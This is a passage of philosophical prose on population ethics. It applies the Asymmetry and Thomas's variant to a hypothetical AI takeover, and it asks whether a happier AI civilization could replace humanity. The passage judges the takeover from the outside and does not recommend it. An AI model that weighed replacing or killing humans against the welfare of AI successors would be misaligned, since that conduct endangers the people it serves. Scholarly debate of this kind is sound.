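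On the simple additive version of the Asymmetry, AI successors can make an outcome worse but not better. If a takeover produced a trillion happy minds and a billion miserable ones, the happy minds would not make up for any human deaths, and the miserable ones would make the outcome worse. Thomas's version is less severe because the happiness of these extra minds could justify the misery among them, though not the killing of people who already existed.

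For people who value humanity for its own sake, how well an AI civilization could replace it depends on what they value about humanity. An AI civilization might complete the scientific work that Knutzen thinks extinction would leave unfinished. But it would be a poor substitute in the eyes of someone who cares about human relationships and traditions, even if the AIs were much happier than we are.
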